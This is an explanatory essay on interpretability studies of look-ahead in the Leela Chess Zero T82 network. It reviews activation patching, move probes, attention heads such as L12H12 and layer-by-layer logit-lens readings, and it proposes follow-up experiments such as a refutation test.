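The June 2024 preprint by Jenner and colleagues covered only the policy network. For the conference version later that year, they repeated the same interventions on the value network, measuring the log odds of a win, taken from the value output, instead of the log odds of the correct move. The results were similar overall for the patched squares, the weight in L12H12 and the piece-movement heads. Disabling L12H12 lowers the log odds of a win by 0.49, which would reduce a 50% chance of winning to 38%. The head is about as important for the value as for the policy. The one new finding was that another head, L14H3, seems very important for the value output.

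The value results rule out the concern that the policy results depend on how the network scores individual moves. They are not independent confirmation, however, because the policy and value networks share the layers in which the interventions take place, which is why Jenner and colleagues expected similar results. Unlike the policy, the value output could take the information directly from h4, but L12H12 is still important for it. When the network's representation of the follow-up is disrupted, its estimated probability of winning also falls, as expected if the mate is the reason for the sacrifice.

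### Effect sizes and what remains unexplained

In the interview, Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be "pretty big" where they appear, but do not appear consistently. A small intervention often lowers the best move's probability from 50% or 60% to around 10%, and sometimes to much less, while a change of the same size at a random place in the network may do nothing. Even after filtering, some puzzles show no effect. The team looked at some of these by hand and could usually find a plausible reason, but Jenner conceded that such explanations might not convince readers. He called the inconsistency one of the main reasons for scepticism about the results.

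Jenner guesses that look-ahead always goes on to some extent, because it is probably hard for a neural network to switch a mechanism off completely in certain positions. In many positions, simpler rules might already be enough to find the move, so damaging the look-ahead would not change the output. This is plausible, but it means that a puzzle in which the interventions do nothing cannot show whether the network looks ahead in that position.

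The filtering also limits how far the results apply. The dataset contains only difficult tactical puzzles that T82 solves, and most moves in a real game are not tactical puzzles with a single winning move. Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In the preprint, they called the findings "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead, which is what a selected sample can establish. The small error margins on the averages do not account for this selection, because they cover only statistical error. Jenner and colleagues warn that unknown systematic errors could be much larger.

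The study is also limited because all its interventions make the correct move less likely, and none makes the network choose a particular different move. The evidence would be stronger if inserting a different future move made the network switch to the 1st move that prepares it. Jenner told Filan that the team had no results of this kind. When they subtracted the direction that a probe associates with the future move from the activations, the network often played worse, but random changes could do similar harm. The probes show more directly that the 3rd move is readable from the activations, while the interventions show that certain squares and connections affect the choice. Interpreting those effects as look-ahead still requires an argument about what the squares and connections represent.

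The order of the computation is also unknown. T82 might start from a rook mate on h4 and then search for a move that makes it possible, or it might start from the knight move and evaluate the sacrifice by computing what could follow. The interventions would probably have similar effects in both cases, and Jenner said the study does not distinguish between them.

The analysis follows only the principal variation of each puzzle, so it also does not test whether T82 compares several lines. Jenner mentioned an informal test on a few positions in which two different first moves lead to a win. Interfering with one of the moves left the network's evaluation high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. The team did not publish this test, partly because it was hard to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

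Jenner and colleagues say their work is limited because it does not precisely describe how T82 looks ahead. They identified important squares and some of the connections between them, but not the full sequence of calculations from the pieces on the board to the chosen move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) made some progress on this with Leela's newer BT4 network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated its attention and feed-forward layers with simpler, more interpretable components, and traced how these affect one another on the way to a move. In one example position, they recovered the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported, along with more of the intermediate steps. Such an example shows how the network arrives at one move, but is still well short of a general algorithm.

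## The opponent's reply: readable in the network, with little measured effect

Patching shows that information on h4 affects the knight move in the g6 puzzle, but not what that information is. Jenner and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to test whether it encodes the rook's move itself. Later studies also trained probes to predict the opponent's moves. These probes can usually identify the square where the reply will land, yet patching that square barely changes the network's choice. Several explanations are possible, and most are compatible with a network that relies on the reply.

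### The probe for the 3rd move

The probe imitates the attention head L12H12, which often carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. An attention head sets the weight between two squares largely by multiplying their activations together, with learned matrices in between. Jenner and colleagues kept this form but trained new matrices to pick out the 3rd move's target. For each square y, the probe computes

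P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y after a given layer, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a learned constant. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the g6 puzzle, V condenses the activations on g6 into 32 numbers, and U does the same for every square on the board. To get each square's score, the probe multiplies that square's 32 numbers by those for g6, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The probe is correct if h4 scores highest.

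The probe needs the 1st move's target, which the researchers can take from the network's output. A second probe of the same form then finds the starting square of the 3rd move (d4 in the example) from that move's target. The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. U and V together contain 2 × 32 × 768 = 49,152 numbers, and other sizes worked about equally well.

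The probe's accuracy for the 3rd move's target square peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters reached only 15%, and a random guess among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time. The 15% probably comes from regularities in the puzzles, such as follow-ups that tend to land near the enemy king, which a probe can pick up because even a random network passes on a scrambled version of the position.

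This control shows that the probe isn't working out the chess by itself. The trained network must have computed something closely related to the follow-up, but this could be a simpler fact, such as that a rook on h4 would attack the king if the file were open. Jenner told Filan that with only the probing result, he would be "pretty worried" about any claims about how the network works. The interventions add evidence that the network uses the information about the third move, but the evidence for the opponent's moves comes almost entirely from probes.

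### Reading the opponent's moves

A probe for the 2nd move can use a shortcut in puzzles like the g6 one. The pawn captures on the square where the knight has just landed, so a probe that is given the 1st move's target can output that same square. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* avoids this by sorting puzzles by where their moves land. It numbers the target squares in order of first appearance. The g6 puzzle is a 112 because the first two moves land on the same square and the 3rd lands elsewhere. In the set 12345, all five moves land on different squares.

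In this set, the probes find both sides' target squares with high accuracy, which generally peaks at layer 13. Accuracy tends to fall for moves further ahead, except that the opponent's 4th move is harder to read than the player's 5th. The study suggests that the network may represent the opponent's moves less directly, or with more uncertainty, than the player's.

The puzzles themselves could also explain the exception. Lichess guarantees that the player has only one winning move at each turn, but the opponent may have several defences that lose equally quickly. The filter removed puzzles with an uncertain 2nd move but did not check the 4th. Suppose the opponent's king can go to either of two squares, and the same queen move mates in both cases. The 5th move is then certain, but the two options for the 4th are equally likely, so even a perfect probe would predict the 4th correctly only half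 the time. To separate the two explanations, researchers could play out the first three moves, run T82 on the resulting position, and keep only puzzles where it gives one reply a high probability.

Probes on the untrained network are notably more accurate for the first two moves than for later ones. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* mentions common patterns in chess openings as a possible reason, but tactical puzzles mostly arise after the opening. A more likely reason is that the first two moves depend mainly on pieces that still stand where the input shows them, whereas by the 5th move several pieces have moved or been captured. In any case, part of the accuracy for the 2nd move requires no trained chess ability, so the gap between the trained and untrained networks is more informative than the accuracy itself.

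### How the choice of puzzles limits the result

Most puzzles in the dataset involve sacrifices, so always guessing that the reply has the same target square as the 1st move would be correct in 83% of the puzzles, without any representation of the reply. No shortcut works as well for the 3rd move, so 92% accuracy would be much less impressive for the 2nd move than it is for the 3rd.

Only about 3,800 of the 22,500 puzzles have different squares for the first two moves. Most of the lines are three moves long, so the set 12345 must be a small part of those puzzles.

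The filter also required the weak network, Little Demon 2, to expect the opponent's reply. Both published versions of the paper by Jenner and colleagues give thresholds of 50% for the reply and 10% for the player's own moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, which builds on the team's published code, describes the same dataset with thresholds of 70% for the reply and 5% for the first move. Sandmann and colleagues also give 70% and 5%. The code therefore probably uses the stricter thresholds, though the papers do not explain the difference.

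The discrepancy makes little difference to the probing results. With either threshold, the reply is the top choice of the much smaller weak network in every puzzle, although this network has an easier task than T82 because it sees the position after the 1st move. The researchers wanted predictable replies because an uncertain reply could confound a study of the player's own moves, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* explains. The dataset suits that purpose, but it contains hardly any positions in which the opponent's reply is difficult to predict.

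### A stronger control in another network

A good control for the reply would be a probe that sees the board and the player's first move but none of the network's calculations. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a model that generates images by gradually removing noise, which they had trained further on pictures of chess puzzles. The model answers by colouring the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Like Leela's policy, the version they probed was trained only on the player's next move and never had to output the reply.

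Their probe scores how likely each square is to be part of the opponent's reply. They excluded the squares of the player's own move because the model already marks those squares, so a probe could identify a recapture just by detecting the mark. They trained the probe on 20,000 puzzles the model had not seen, chose the settings on a second set, and tested once on 3,679 others.

Razlighi and colleagues then trained the same probe on several other inputs, including a full description of the board as seen from each square, that description plus the correct first move, and the image model's activations from before its chess training. The probes predicted both the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up better from the chess-trained model's activations than from any of these inputs.

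This is better evidence of an encoded reply than a comparison with random parameters, because it accounts for replies that are easy to guess. But the probe has a single layer and can't calculate much, so beating it shows only that the model has done some relevant chess computation. A small chess network might guess the replies just as well. The probed model is also a far weaker player than T82 and finds the best move in at most about 40% of the test puzzles. Nobody has published the same comparison for Leela.

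### The missing effect

If T82 used the reply in the same way as the follow-up, patching the reply's target should make the correct move less likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* tested this in every puzzle set with more than 50 examples. No 2nd or 4th move with its own target square had a significant direct effect in any of these sets.

Jenner and colleagues had found much the same in the 17% of their puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, the 2nd move's target is one of the "other squares" in their comparison, which uses the largest effect among those squares in each puzzle. The average effect for the 2nd move's target therefore can't be higher than the average for the other squares. In the remaining 83%, both moves land on the same square, so patching can't separate them. Changing the activations on g6,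 for example, disturbs whatever the network stores there about both the knight and the pawn.

They also tested whether L12H12 carries information about the follow-up (the 3rd move) to the target square of the reply (the 2nd move). A search program passes values back one move at a time, from the follow-up to the reply and then to the 1st move. If L12H12 did the same, cutting its connection from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd's should do considerable damage. In puzzles where the squares differ, this had even less effect than cutting the connection to the 1st move's target. L12H12 therefore does not seem to pass information back through the reply, though other heads might.

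### An obvious reply

Jenner and colleagues suggest that the 2nd move may seem unimportant because it is usually obvious in their puzzles. They don't explain how this would remove the effect, but one likely reason is that patching can detect only information that differs between the original and the altered position. In the g6 puzzle, the alteration on h6 blocks the rook's check, but Black's pawn still takes the knight. If the network stores the same information about the capture in both runs, replacing it changes nothing, even if the choice of the knight move depends on it completely.

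The rules for choosing altered positions probably make this common. They tend to exclude changes that let the opponent make an obvious new capture on the first move's target square, so the remaining changes must spoil the move in subtler ways, often by preventing the follow-up while leaving the reply the same. Neither study reports how often the best reply differs between the two positions.

Another set of puzzles could test this. The replies would need to be hard to find, meaning that T82 rates them highly after the 1st move but the weak network does not. Each altered position would also need a different best reply from the original. If patching the reply's target still had no effect, the reason could not be that the reply was obvious.

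### Information on other squares

The network may also store information about the reply somewhere other than its target square. In the g6 puzzle, the capture helps White mainly because the pawn leaves h7, which opens the file between the rook on h4 and the king on h8, so the network needs to encode that h7 will be empty. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* found no significant effect for starting squares in puzzles of this type, but the pawn leaves h7 in the altered position too, so the same problem applies.

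Information about the opponent's reply could also be on h4. A rook there gives mate only because the capture has opened the file, so the network's information about the mate may already include the reply. Patching h4 would then disturb information about both moves, and the study would attribute the whole effect to the 3rd move. The probe results for the set 12345 don't rule this out, since a network can store the same fact in more than one place.

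If two squares each contain enough information about the reply, replacing either one alone may have no effect. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* similarly notes that patching finds direct effects but can miss effects spread over several components. Researchers could patch several squares at once, or adapt the experiment on piece-movement heads. For a reply by a bishop, they would block the information that leaves the reply's target square through the bishop heads. Jenner and colleagues blocked information this way only for the player's 3rd move.

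One place to look is an attention head that Jenner and colleagues noticed but did not report in their paper. It seems to follow the opponent's likely moves. In a post about the project, Jenner explained that the team often struggled to turn such observations into systematic experiments.

### A blind spot in the measure

The studies test for a fall in the log odds of the correct move. This makes sense for the player's own follow-up, but overlooking the opponent's best reply makes a move look better, as with moves A and B in the earlier example.

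Suppose the correct move leaves the player at +3 after the best reply and at +10 after any other. There is also a tempting move, which leaves the player at −5 after the best reply and at +8 after any other. To turn these values into probabilities, assume that the log odds of the correct move are half the difference between the two moves' values. (The factor of one half is arbitrary.)

| Reply hidden from the network | Value of the correct move | Value of the tempting move | Log odds of the correct move | Probability of the correct move |
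|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | +3 | −5 | 4 | 98% |
| best reply to the correct move | +10 | −5 | 7.5 | over 99.9% |
| best reply to the tempting move | +3 | +8 | −2.5 | 8% |

Hiding the best reply to the correct move raises the correct move's log odds by 3.5. A test for a reduction would therefore find none, even though this network takes every reply into account. Hiding the best reply to the tempting move lowers the correct move's log odds by 6.5, and the network then plays the wrong move. Jenner and colleagues patched the squares where replies to tempting alternatives land, but they grouped these with all the other squares and did not report their effects separately.

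The difference between the two sides follows from minimax, in which the player chooses the highest value and the opponent chooses the lowest. Removing one of the player's options therefore can't raise the value, and removing one of the opponent's can't lower it. A network that looked ahead perfectly through best replies could show a large effect for the 3rd move and none for the 2nd, as T82 does, but a network that ignored the reply would also show no effect for the 2nd. The missing effect is therefore not evidence for or against this kind of look-ahead.

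The argument is weaker when the player's follow-up depends on the reply, as in the g6 puzzle. If the network lost its information about the capture, it might fail to find the rook's mate and rate the knight move lower. But taking the knight is Black's only legal answer to the check, so the network might instead treat the check as immediate mate and rate the knight move higher. These opposite effects could partly cancel out when averaged over many puzzles.

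Patching hides information, but it also inserts activations from another position. If the opponent has a stronger reply on the same square in that other position, patching could make the correct move look worse. Researchers could check for both problems by counting how often patching the reply raises the log odds and how often it lowers them, and by separating the puzzles in which the follow-up works only after that reply.

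### The refutation test

The example suggests an experiment that would be much more sensitive to the opponent's moves. It would use positions where a tempting move fails because of a single reply, called the refutation. If the network rejects the move because it represents the refutation, hiding the refutation should make the network play the move.

The existing methods could be adapted in four steps:

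1. Use a chess engine to find positions where the tempting move would be best if the opponent did not have the refutation. T82 should reject the move and the weak network should choose it, which would show that it is tempting.
2. Make a small change to each position that prevents the refutation and little else. T82 should now play the tempting move.
3. Run T82 on the original position, but replace the activations on the refutation's target square with those from the altered position, one layer at a time.
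4. Measure how far the log odds of the tempting move rise, and how often it becomes the network's first choice.

The refutation's target square would have to differ from those of both candidate moves and of the player's follow-ups. Otherwise, the effect could come from disturbing the player's own moves, as it could in the 83% of puzzles with a shared square.

A variation on the g6 puzzle shows how this could work. In a comment on the post about the study by Jenner and colleagues, p.b. points out that the knight sacrifice fails if Black has a bishop on d2. After the pawn takes the knight and the rook gives check on h4, the bishop can drop back to h6 and block. The refutation is the 4th move of the line rather than the 2nd, but the test is the same. If e3 is empty, a white pawn there would close the bishop's diagonal and make the sacrifice work again. Copying the h6 activations from the position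 with the pawn into the run without it should make T82 more likely to play the knight to g6.

The square h6 lies on the rook's path to the king, so patching it might affect the knight move for reasons unrelated to the opponent's reply. One control would add the same pawn on e3 in a position without the black bishop, where the pawn prevents no refutation, and patch h6 in the same way. Another would patch the target squares of black moves that do not stop the mate. If the network switched moves only when the patched square was the refutation's, this would be good evidence that it uses information about the opponent's reply.

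Such a result would also go further than Jenner and colleagues' interventions on the player's own moves, which only make the correct move less likely, because the researchers would predict in advance which wrong move the network will play. The test would not settle how the network learned about the refutation, since a stored pattern with an exception for bishops on that diagonal would also depend on whether h6 is available.

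No published study appears to have run this refutation test on a chess network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* comes closest. It patches squares in positions where T82 is undecided between two moves, and finds that disturbing the player's squares in one line often makes the first move of the other line more likely. But it examines the player's moves in the two lines, and again requires a reply that the weak network rates at 70% or more. Its altered positions also have to make both candidate moves worse, while the refutation test needs an alteration that makes one of them better.

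Razlighi and colleagues ran a related test by changing the board. They removed one piece or moved it to a neighbouring square, without touching the squares of the original solution, and used Stockfish to check whether the best move had changed. The image model kept its original move in 82.3% of cases where the best move stayed the same, but in only 35.3% of cases where it changed. In the changed cases, the model found the new best move 39.5% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a random legal move. Copying the move from the most similar training position kept the original move at nearly the same rate whether the best move stayed the same (36.2%) or changed (32.1%).

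The model therefore responds to small changes that matter, which simple recall of similar positions does not explain. But some of these changes affect the opponent's defences and others give the player a new attack, and the results do not separate the two kinds. An easy first step would be to sort the changed positions by whether the change added or removed a refutation. This would show how well the model's moves account for the opponent's replies, though only intervening on the activations could show whether the model does this by representing those replies.

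## Longer lines of play and choices between lines

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line in each puzzle and looked mainly at the 3rd move. A person working out a combination may look further ahead and also compare lines that start with different moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* tests whether T82 does either, mostly with the same methods.

### Sorting puzzles by target squares

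The study groups the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because the results depend heavily on this. Each group has a label, such as 112 or 12345, in which each digit stands for one move's target square. The squares are numbered in the order they first appear.

| Set | Example of a line | Target squares |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | White's knight goes to g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h4 | g6, g6, h4 |
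| 123 | White's knight gives check on c7, the king steps to d8, and the knight takes a rook on a8 | c7, d8, a8 |
| 122 | White's rook gives check on a8, Black blocks with a rook on d8, and White takes it | a8, d8, d8 |
| 11223 | White's bishop takes on h7 and the king takes it, White's knight gives check on g5 and a bishop takes it, and White's queen gives check on h5 | h7, h7, g5, g5, h5 |

An M before the digits means that the line ends in mate, and an N means that it does not, so the g6 puzzle is an M112. For single lines, the study reports only sets with at least 50 puzzles.

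Three letters describe the squares on which three successive moves land, starting with one of the player's moves anywhere in a line. In the pattern AAC, the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, and the player then moves to a different square. In ABC, all three moves land on different squares. In ACC, the player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. The set 11223 contains AAC twice, in moves 1 to 3 and again in moves 3 to 5.

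### The 5th and 7th moves

In most sets of five-move puzzles, patching the 5th move's target square makes the correct 1st move less likely. The effect is strong for 11223, moderate for 11234 and barely visible for 11233. In sets such as 11231, where the 5th move returns to an earlier target square, patching cannot separate the 5th move's effect from the earlier move's.

For the 7th move, the study collected about 2,200 puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves. Patching the 7th move's target has a small effect in most sets. In the set 1123456, a probe finds that target only slightly more often than a probe trained on a network with random parameters. The study concludes that the 7th move is probably near the limit of T82's look-ahead. (It describes this as looking "up to seven moves ahead", but the count includes the present move. The 7th move is the player's fourth.)

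The puzzles could also explain the limit. Long puzzles are scarce, so the study relaxed its conditions. The weak network could give the 1st move a probability of up to 20% and did not have to expect the opponent's reply. T82 had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but not to the 5th or 7th, so in some puzzles it may expect a different continuation. Uncertainty about the opponent's replies also compounds over a long line. If each of the opponent's three replies had an 80% chance of being the one in the puzzle, the whole line would occur only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and even a network that looked ahead perfectly could not reliably predict the 7th move. A probe also needs many examples to learn from, and 2,200 puzzles are few when spread over many sets.

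### The same patterns at different depths

The size of the patching effect follows a similar order at each depth. The table groups the sets by move, and the groups for the 5th and 7th moves differ only in their last three digits.

| Move whose target is patched | ACC | ABC | AAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 122, weakest | 123, middle | 112, strongest |
| 5th | 12344, weakest | 12345, middle | 12334, strongest |
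| 7th | 1123344, weakest | 1123345, about equal to AAC | 1123334, about equal to ABC |

The study suggests that T82 processes the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves with similar mechanisms. That would favour look-ahead over stored patterns, since a network that had memorised combinations of each length separately would not need to treat them alike. But any method that judged these positions well might produce the same order, because some squares matter more than others in the chess itself. After a sacrifice, the player is behind until the follow-up works, so a great deal depends on one square. When Black blocks a check, Black might have been able to block on a different square, and White might have captured there instead, so less depends on any one capture.

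The attention head L12H12 is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because it is the same component each time. In short lines, it often carries information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's. In the sets 11223 and 11112, it also carries information directly from the 5th move's target to the 1st move's, and does so more weakly in 11234. In a few seven-move sets, it helps slightly to carry information from the 7th move's target to the 1st move's. When AAC occurs twice in a line, the later occurrence usually matters more.

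These direct connections do not resemble a search program, which would pass a result back one move at a time. In 11223, however, L12H12 also moves information from the 5th move's target to the 3rd move's, and the head L13H3, one layer later, moves information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's. Together they could pass information back in two steps. The study does not test whether L13H3 passes on the information that L12H12 moved. Researchers could test this by cutting the first connection and checking whether cutting the second then has less effect.

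### What the three heads do

L13H3 and a third head, L12H17, both carry information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's, mainly in five-move lines that begin with a capture on the 1st move's target. They differ in how these lines end:

- L12H17 matters most when the 4th and 5th moves land on different squares, especially if the 5th returns to the square of the 1st. In lines that return in this way, T82 relies on it more than on L12H12.
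- L13H3 matters when the 4th move lands on the same square as either the 3rd or the 5th. Its effect is smaller than that of the other two heads.

Sandmann and colleagues tested these heads on forgotten puzzles, in which T82 finds the solution at a middle layer but does not play it. In both heads, removing the single weight from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's had an unusually large effect, as it does in L12H12. They found no visible effect for L11H10 and L11H13, the two heads that respond when all three moves land on one square.

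They also found that L13H3 partly makes up for the loss of L12H12. They tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching the 3rd move's target had a clear effect and the correct move was still the top choice at the second-to-last layer. Removing the weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move as the top choice at that layer in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed the head's other 4,095 weights instead. Also removing the corresponding weight in L13H3 raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Experiments that disable one head at a time therefore underestimate how much T82 depends on this information.

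L12H12 is much more important in lines that end in mate, while L12H17 is more important in lines that do not. A search program needs no such division, because it treats mate as the best possible result. The split suggests that T82 has learned specialised methods for common kinds of tactics. Those methods could still involve look-ahead, but L12H12 might do something narrower than its connections suggest, such as marking the square from which a piece could give mate. If so, it would not need to represent how many moves away the mate is, which would explain why it responds to the 3rd move in one puzzle and the 5th in another.

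Several sets do not fit the rules for L12H12. One is 12334, which includes a longer version of the smothered mate: a knight gives check on h6, the king moves to h8, the queen sacrifices itself on g8, a rook takes it, and the knight mates on f7. The last three moves form an AAC, so L12H12 should mainly carry information from the 5th move's target, but it mainly carries information from the 3rd move's target. In 12344, the head should have some effect between the 3rd and 1st moves' targets, but the study finds none and describes the head as doing something else entirely. In 1234567, the head seems to connect squares that are not targets in the line.

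The description of L12H17 also has exceptions. The study lists 11222 and 12223 among the sets that respond strongly to this head, but neither fits the pattern it describes. The study argues that its rules are not based on selected examples, because it analysed every set with enough puzzles. However, it derived the rules from the same puzzles it uses to support them. Testing the rules' predictions on new puzzles would be fairer, especially with so many sets and heads to compare.

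### Two promising first moves

To find out whether T82 considers more than one line, the study looked for positions where it is undecided between two first moves. The main conditions were:

- T82 gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either move, T82 gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one follow-up at least 70%.
- One of the two lines is the puzzle's solution, which is three moves long and does not end in mate.
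- The player's four moves in the two lines land on four different squares.

The study also kept only puzzles where the weak network failed to find the solution and predicted the opponent's reply. The filters left 609 of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles. The study groups puzzles by their target squares and plots results for four groups, of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. Even after this filtering, the two first moves had noticeably different probabilities in half to two thirds of the puzzles.

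Patching the target square of either line's first move consistently makes the other line's first move more likely. Patching the target square of either line's follow-up move often does the same. The effect is strongest in the groups where L12H12 is most active. This head seems to carry information separately within each line, from the follow-up's target square to that line's first move.

Part of this effect is arithmetic, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1. If B's score falls, A becomes more likely even if A's score stays the same. With only two possible moves, the log odds of A are A's score minus B's score, so lowering B's score by 1 raises A's log odds by 1. The experiment therefore does not show that T82 compares the lines before the final step. It does show that, in the same position, damaging A's follow-up can weaken A and damaging B's follow-up can weaken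 B, so T82 appears to represent a follow-up to each of the two first moves within one forward pass.

That is closer to search than anything in the single-line experiments. A search program can also evaluate each first move separately and compare the results only at the end. If T82 works out where two lines lead and then selects the better one at the output, it meets a modest definition of search. Because the groups are small and the results are averaged over them, the experiments don't show how often this happens.

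Lin and colleagues found similar separation in the newer BT4 network, using ordinary positions instead of selected puzzles. They broke the network's computation into many small features and listed the 100 that most affected each of the two moves it rated highest. On average, the two lists overlapped by 7.05%, which corresponds to about 13 shared features. This percentage is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. The overlap fell to 1.63% when the network rated one move clearly above the other, and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Disabling a feature also affected later features for the same move more than those for the other move.

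BT4 thus computes support for several moves in parallel. This is partly due to the network's design, in which each move's score depends directly on only the squares where the move starts and ends. Many of the features describe the present position, such as which squares a rook defends, so they do not necessarily represent future moves.

### Either line is enough

In the informal test Jenner described to Filan, the network's evaluation stayed high unless the team interfered with both of the moves that could begin a mating sequence. Jenner compared this to a logical "or" and to taking a maximum, which is how minimax values a position when the player is to move.

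But simply adding up evidence could give the same result. Suppose the log odds of a win start at −3, and each available mate adds 6. The log odds are then 9 with both mates, 3 with one and −3 with none, which give winning probabilities of over 99.9%, about 95% and about 5%. Blocking one mate hardly changes the probability, while blocking both cuts it to about 5%, even though the calculation never takes a maximum. Measuring log odds would help to separate the two explanations, because blocking one of two equally good lines would lower the log odds by 6 if the network added them, but leave the log odds unchanged if it took the maximum.

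Jenner also said that the two sequences ended similarly, so the network might have represented one mate and two ways to reach it. The test therefore gives weaker evidence that the network represents separate lines than the experiment with four different target squares does.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* also examines positions with two mates. None of the Lichess puzzles had two first moves that each forced mate on the 3rd move through a sacrifice, so the study used positions made by hand. T82 sometimes chose neither mate. Even then, L12H12's largest weights, though weak, were on squares from those lines. Some weights connected the follow-up in one line to the first move in the other, which did not happen in the puzzles without mate. In another 10 puzzles, the first two moves were the same but the player could then mate in two ways. In the example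 shown, both mates supported the first move, although L12H12 contributed little.

### Several replies to one move

All these experiments give the player a choice, at the first move or at the follow-up. A game tree must also include the opponent's choices. The player needs only one good option, but a first move is good only if the player has an answer to *every* reply.

Suppose White sacrifices a knight, and Black can take it with either a pawn or the king. White can mate after either capture, but on different squares. The sacrifice forces mate only if both mates work, so a network that accounted for both replies would need something like a logical "and". Disturbing either mate should make the network much less likely to play the sacrifice, and disturbing both should have little further effect. If White instead has two independent ways to mate, disturbing just one should have little effect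 on the evaluation.

None of the published experiments on T82 tests this, and their puzzles are poorly suited to testing it. Jenner and colleagues kept only positions with one obvious reply, and the experiment with two first moves requires one likely reply to each move. Lin and colleagues compare the features behind the player's different moves, not the opponent's different replies to one of those moves.

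The test could use existing methods, and because researchers would disturb only the player's follow-ups, it would avoid the difficulties of patching the opponent's target squares. It would need positions where the opponent has two serious replies that require different answers, and T82 would have to find both answers when given the later positions. If patching affected T82's choice of the sacrifice only when it disturbed the mate that follows Black's more likely capture, this would suggest that T82 follows one expected reply to each first move instead of checking every reply.

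## Layer-by-layer readings: solutions found and then discarded

The experiments described so far measure changes in T82's output, mostly on puzzles it solves. Sandmann and colleagues instead read out a move after every layer, which shows when the correct move becomes the top choice and whether it remains so. The first version of their paper appeared in 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and a much longer revision followed in 2026. The researchers found thousands of *forgotten puzzles*, in which the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output.

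### Reading a move before the last layer

Their method, the *logit lens*, comes from research on language models. It sends the activations from an earlier layer directly to the network's output stage, skipping the layers in between. This can work because each layer adds to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so their format stays similar throughout the network.

T82 makes this harder because it rescales the activations after every addition. If h is the list of activations on one square and F is what an attention or feed-forward step contributes, the new activations are

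h_new = LayerNorm(αh + F)

where α is a constant of about 2.34. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. To read layer 8, Sandmann and colleagues run the network normally up to that layer and set F to zero in every later step. They keep the learned scales but also set the later layers' learned constants to zero.

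After layer 8, no more information moves between squares, and later layers add nothing new. The usual policy output then turns the activations on all 64 squares into a probability for every legal move. Each layer therefore has its own policy, which can play whole games by choosing the most probable move. Layers are numbered from 0, so there are readings for the input, layers 0 to 13, and the complete network, which includes layer 14.

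The output stage was built to read only the last layer, so a low probability at layer 8 may mean that the information is present in a form the output stage can't yet use. Whether the method keeps the learned constants matters less, since this changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Some versions of the logit lens train a separate decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, but this would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find.

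### Most of the strength comes late

Sandmann and colleagues entered all these policies in a tournament, where each played 6,400 games. They also ran each policy as a bot on Lichess, where it played only against other bots. The table lists some of the ratings.

| Policy read from | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
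| Layer 8 | 1030 | 906 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Complete network | 2268 | 2099 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5 and then barely changes for six layers. The last three layers add 1,151 points, or 60% of the total gain. This late rise begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the head that often carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the middle layers compute information about future moves, and that the late layers bring it to the squares that determine each move's score. This fits the patching results of Jenner and colleagues, but some of the late rise could come from the change of format.

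Studies of Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players at a chosen skill level, also point to the later layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the same network relies on deeper attention layers at higher skill settings. A LessWrong post, *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?*, applied the logit lens to 500 knight forks and found that the forking move most often becomes readable in the sixth of eight layers. The best move in every position was a knight move, so the result may concern knight moves in general rather than forks in particular.

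Playing strength rises steadily across the layers, but the top-ranked move in individual positions often changes. In 10,000 positions from games between engines, T82's ranking of the moves has little in common with its final ranking until about layer 12. In one puzzle that T82 solves, nearly a mirror image of the g6 puzzle, Black's knight gives check on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h6. The knight move first leads at layer 6, falls behind a queen check at layers 9 and 10, and regains the lead at layer 11. At layer 12, the rook's move to h6 leads with 52%. The knight move then recovers to 49% at layer 13 and 88% in the final output.

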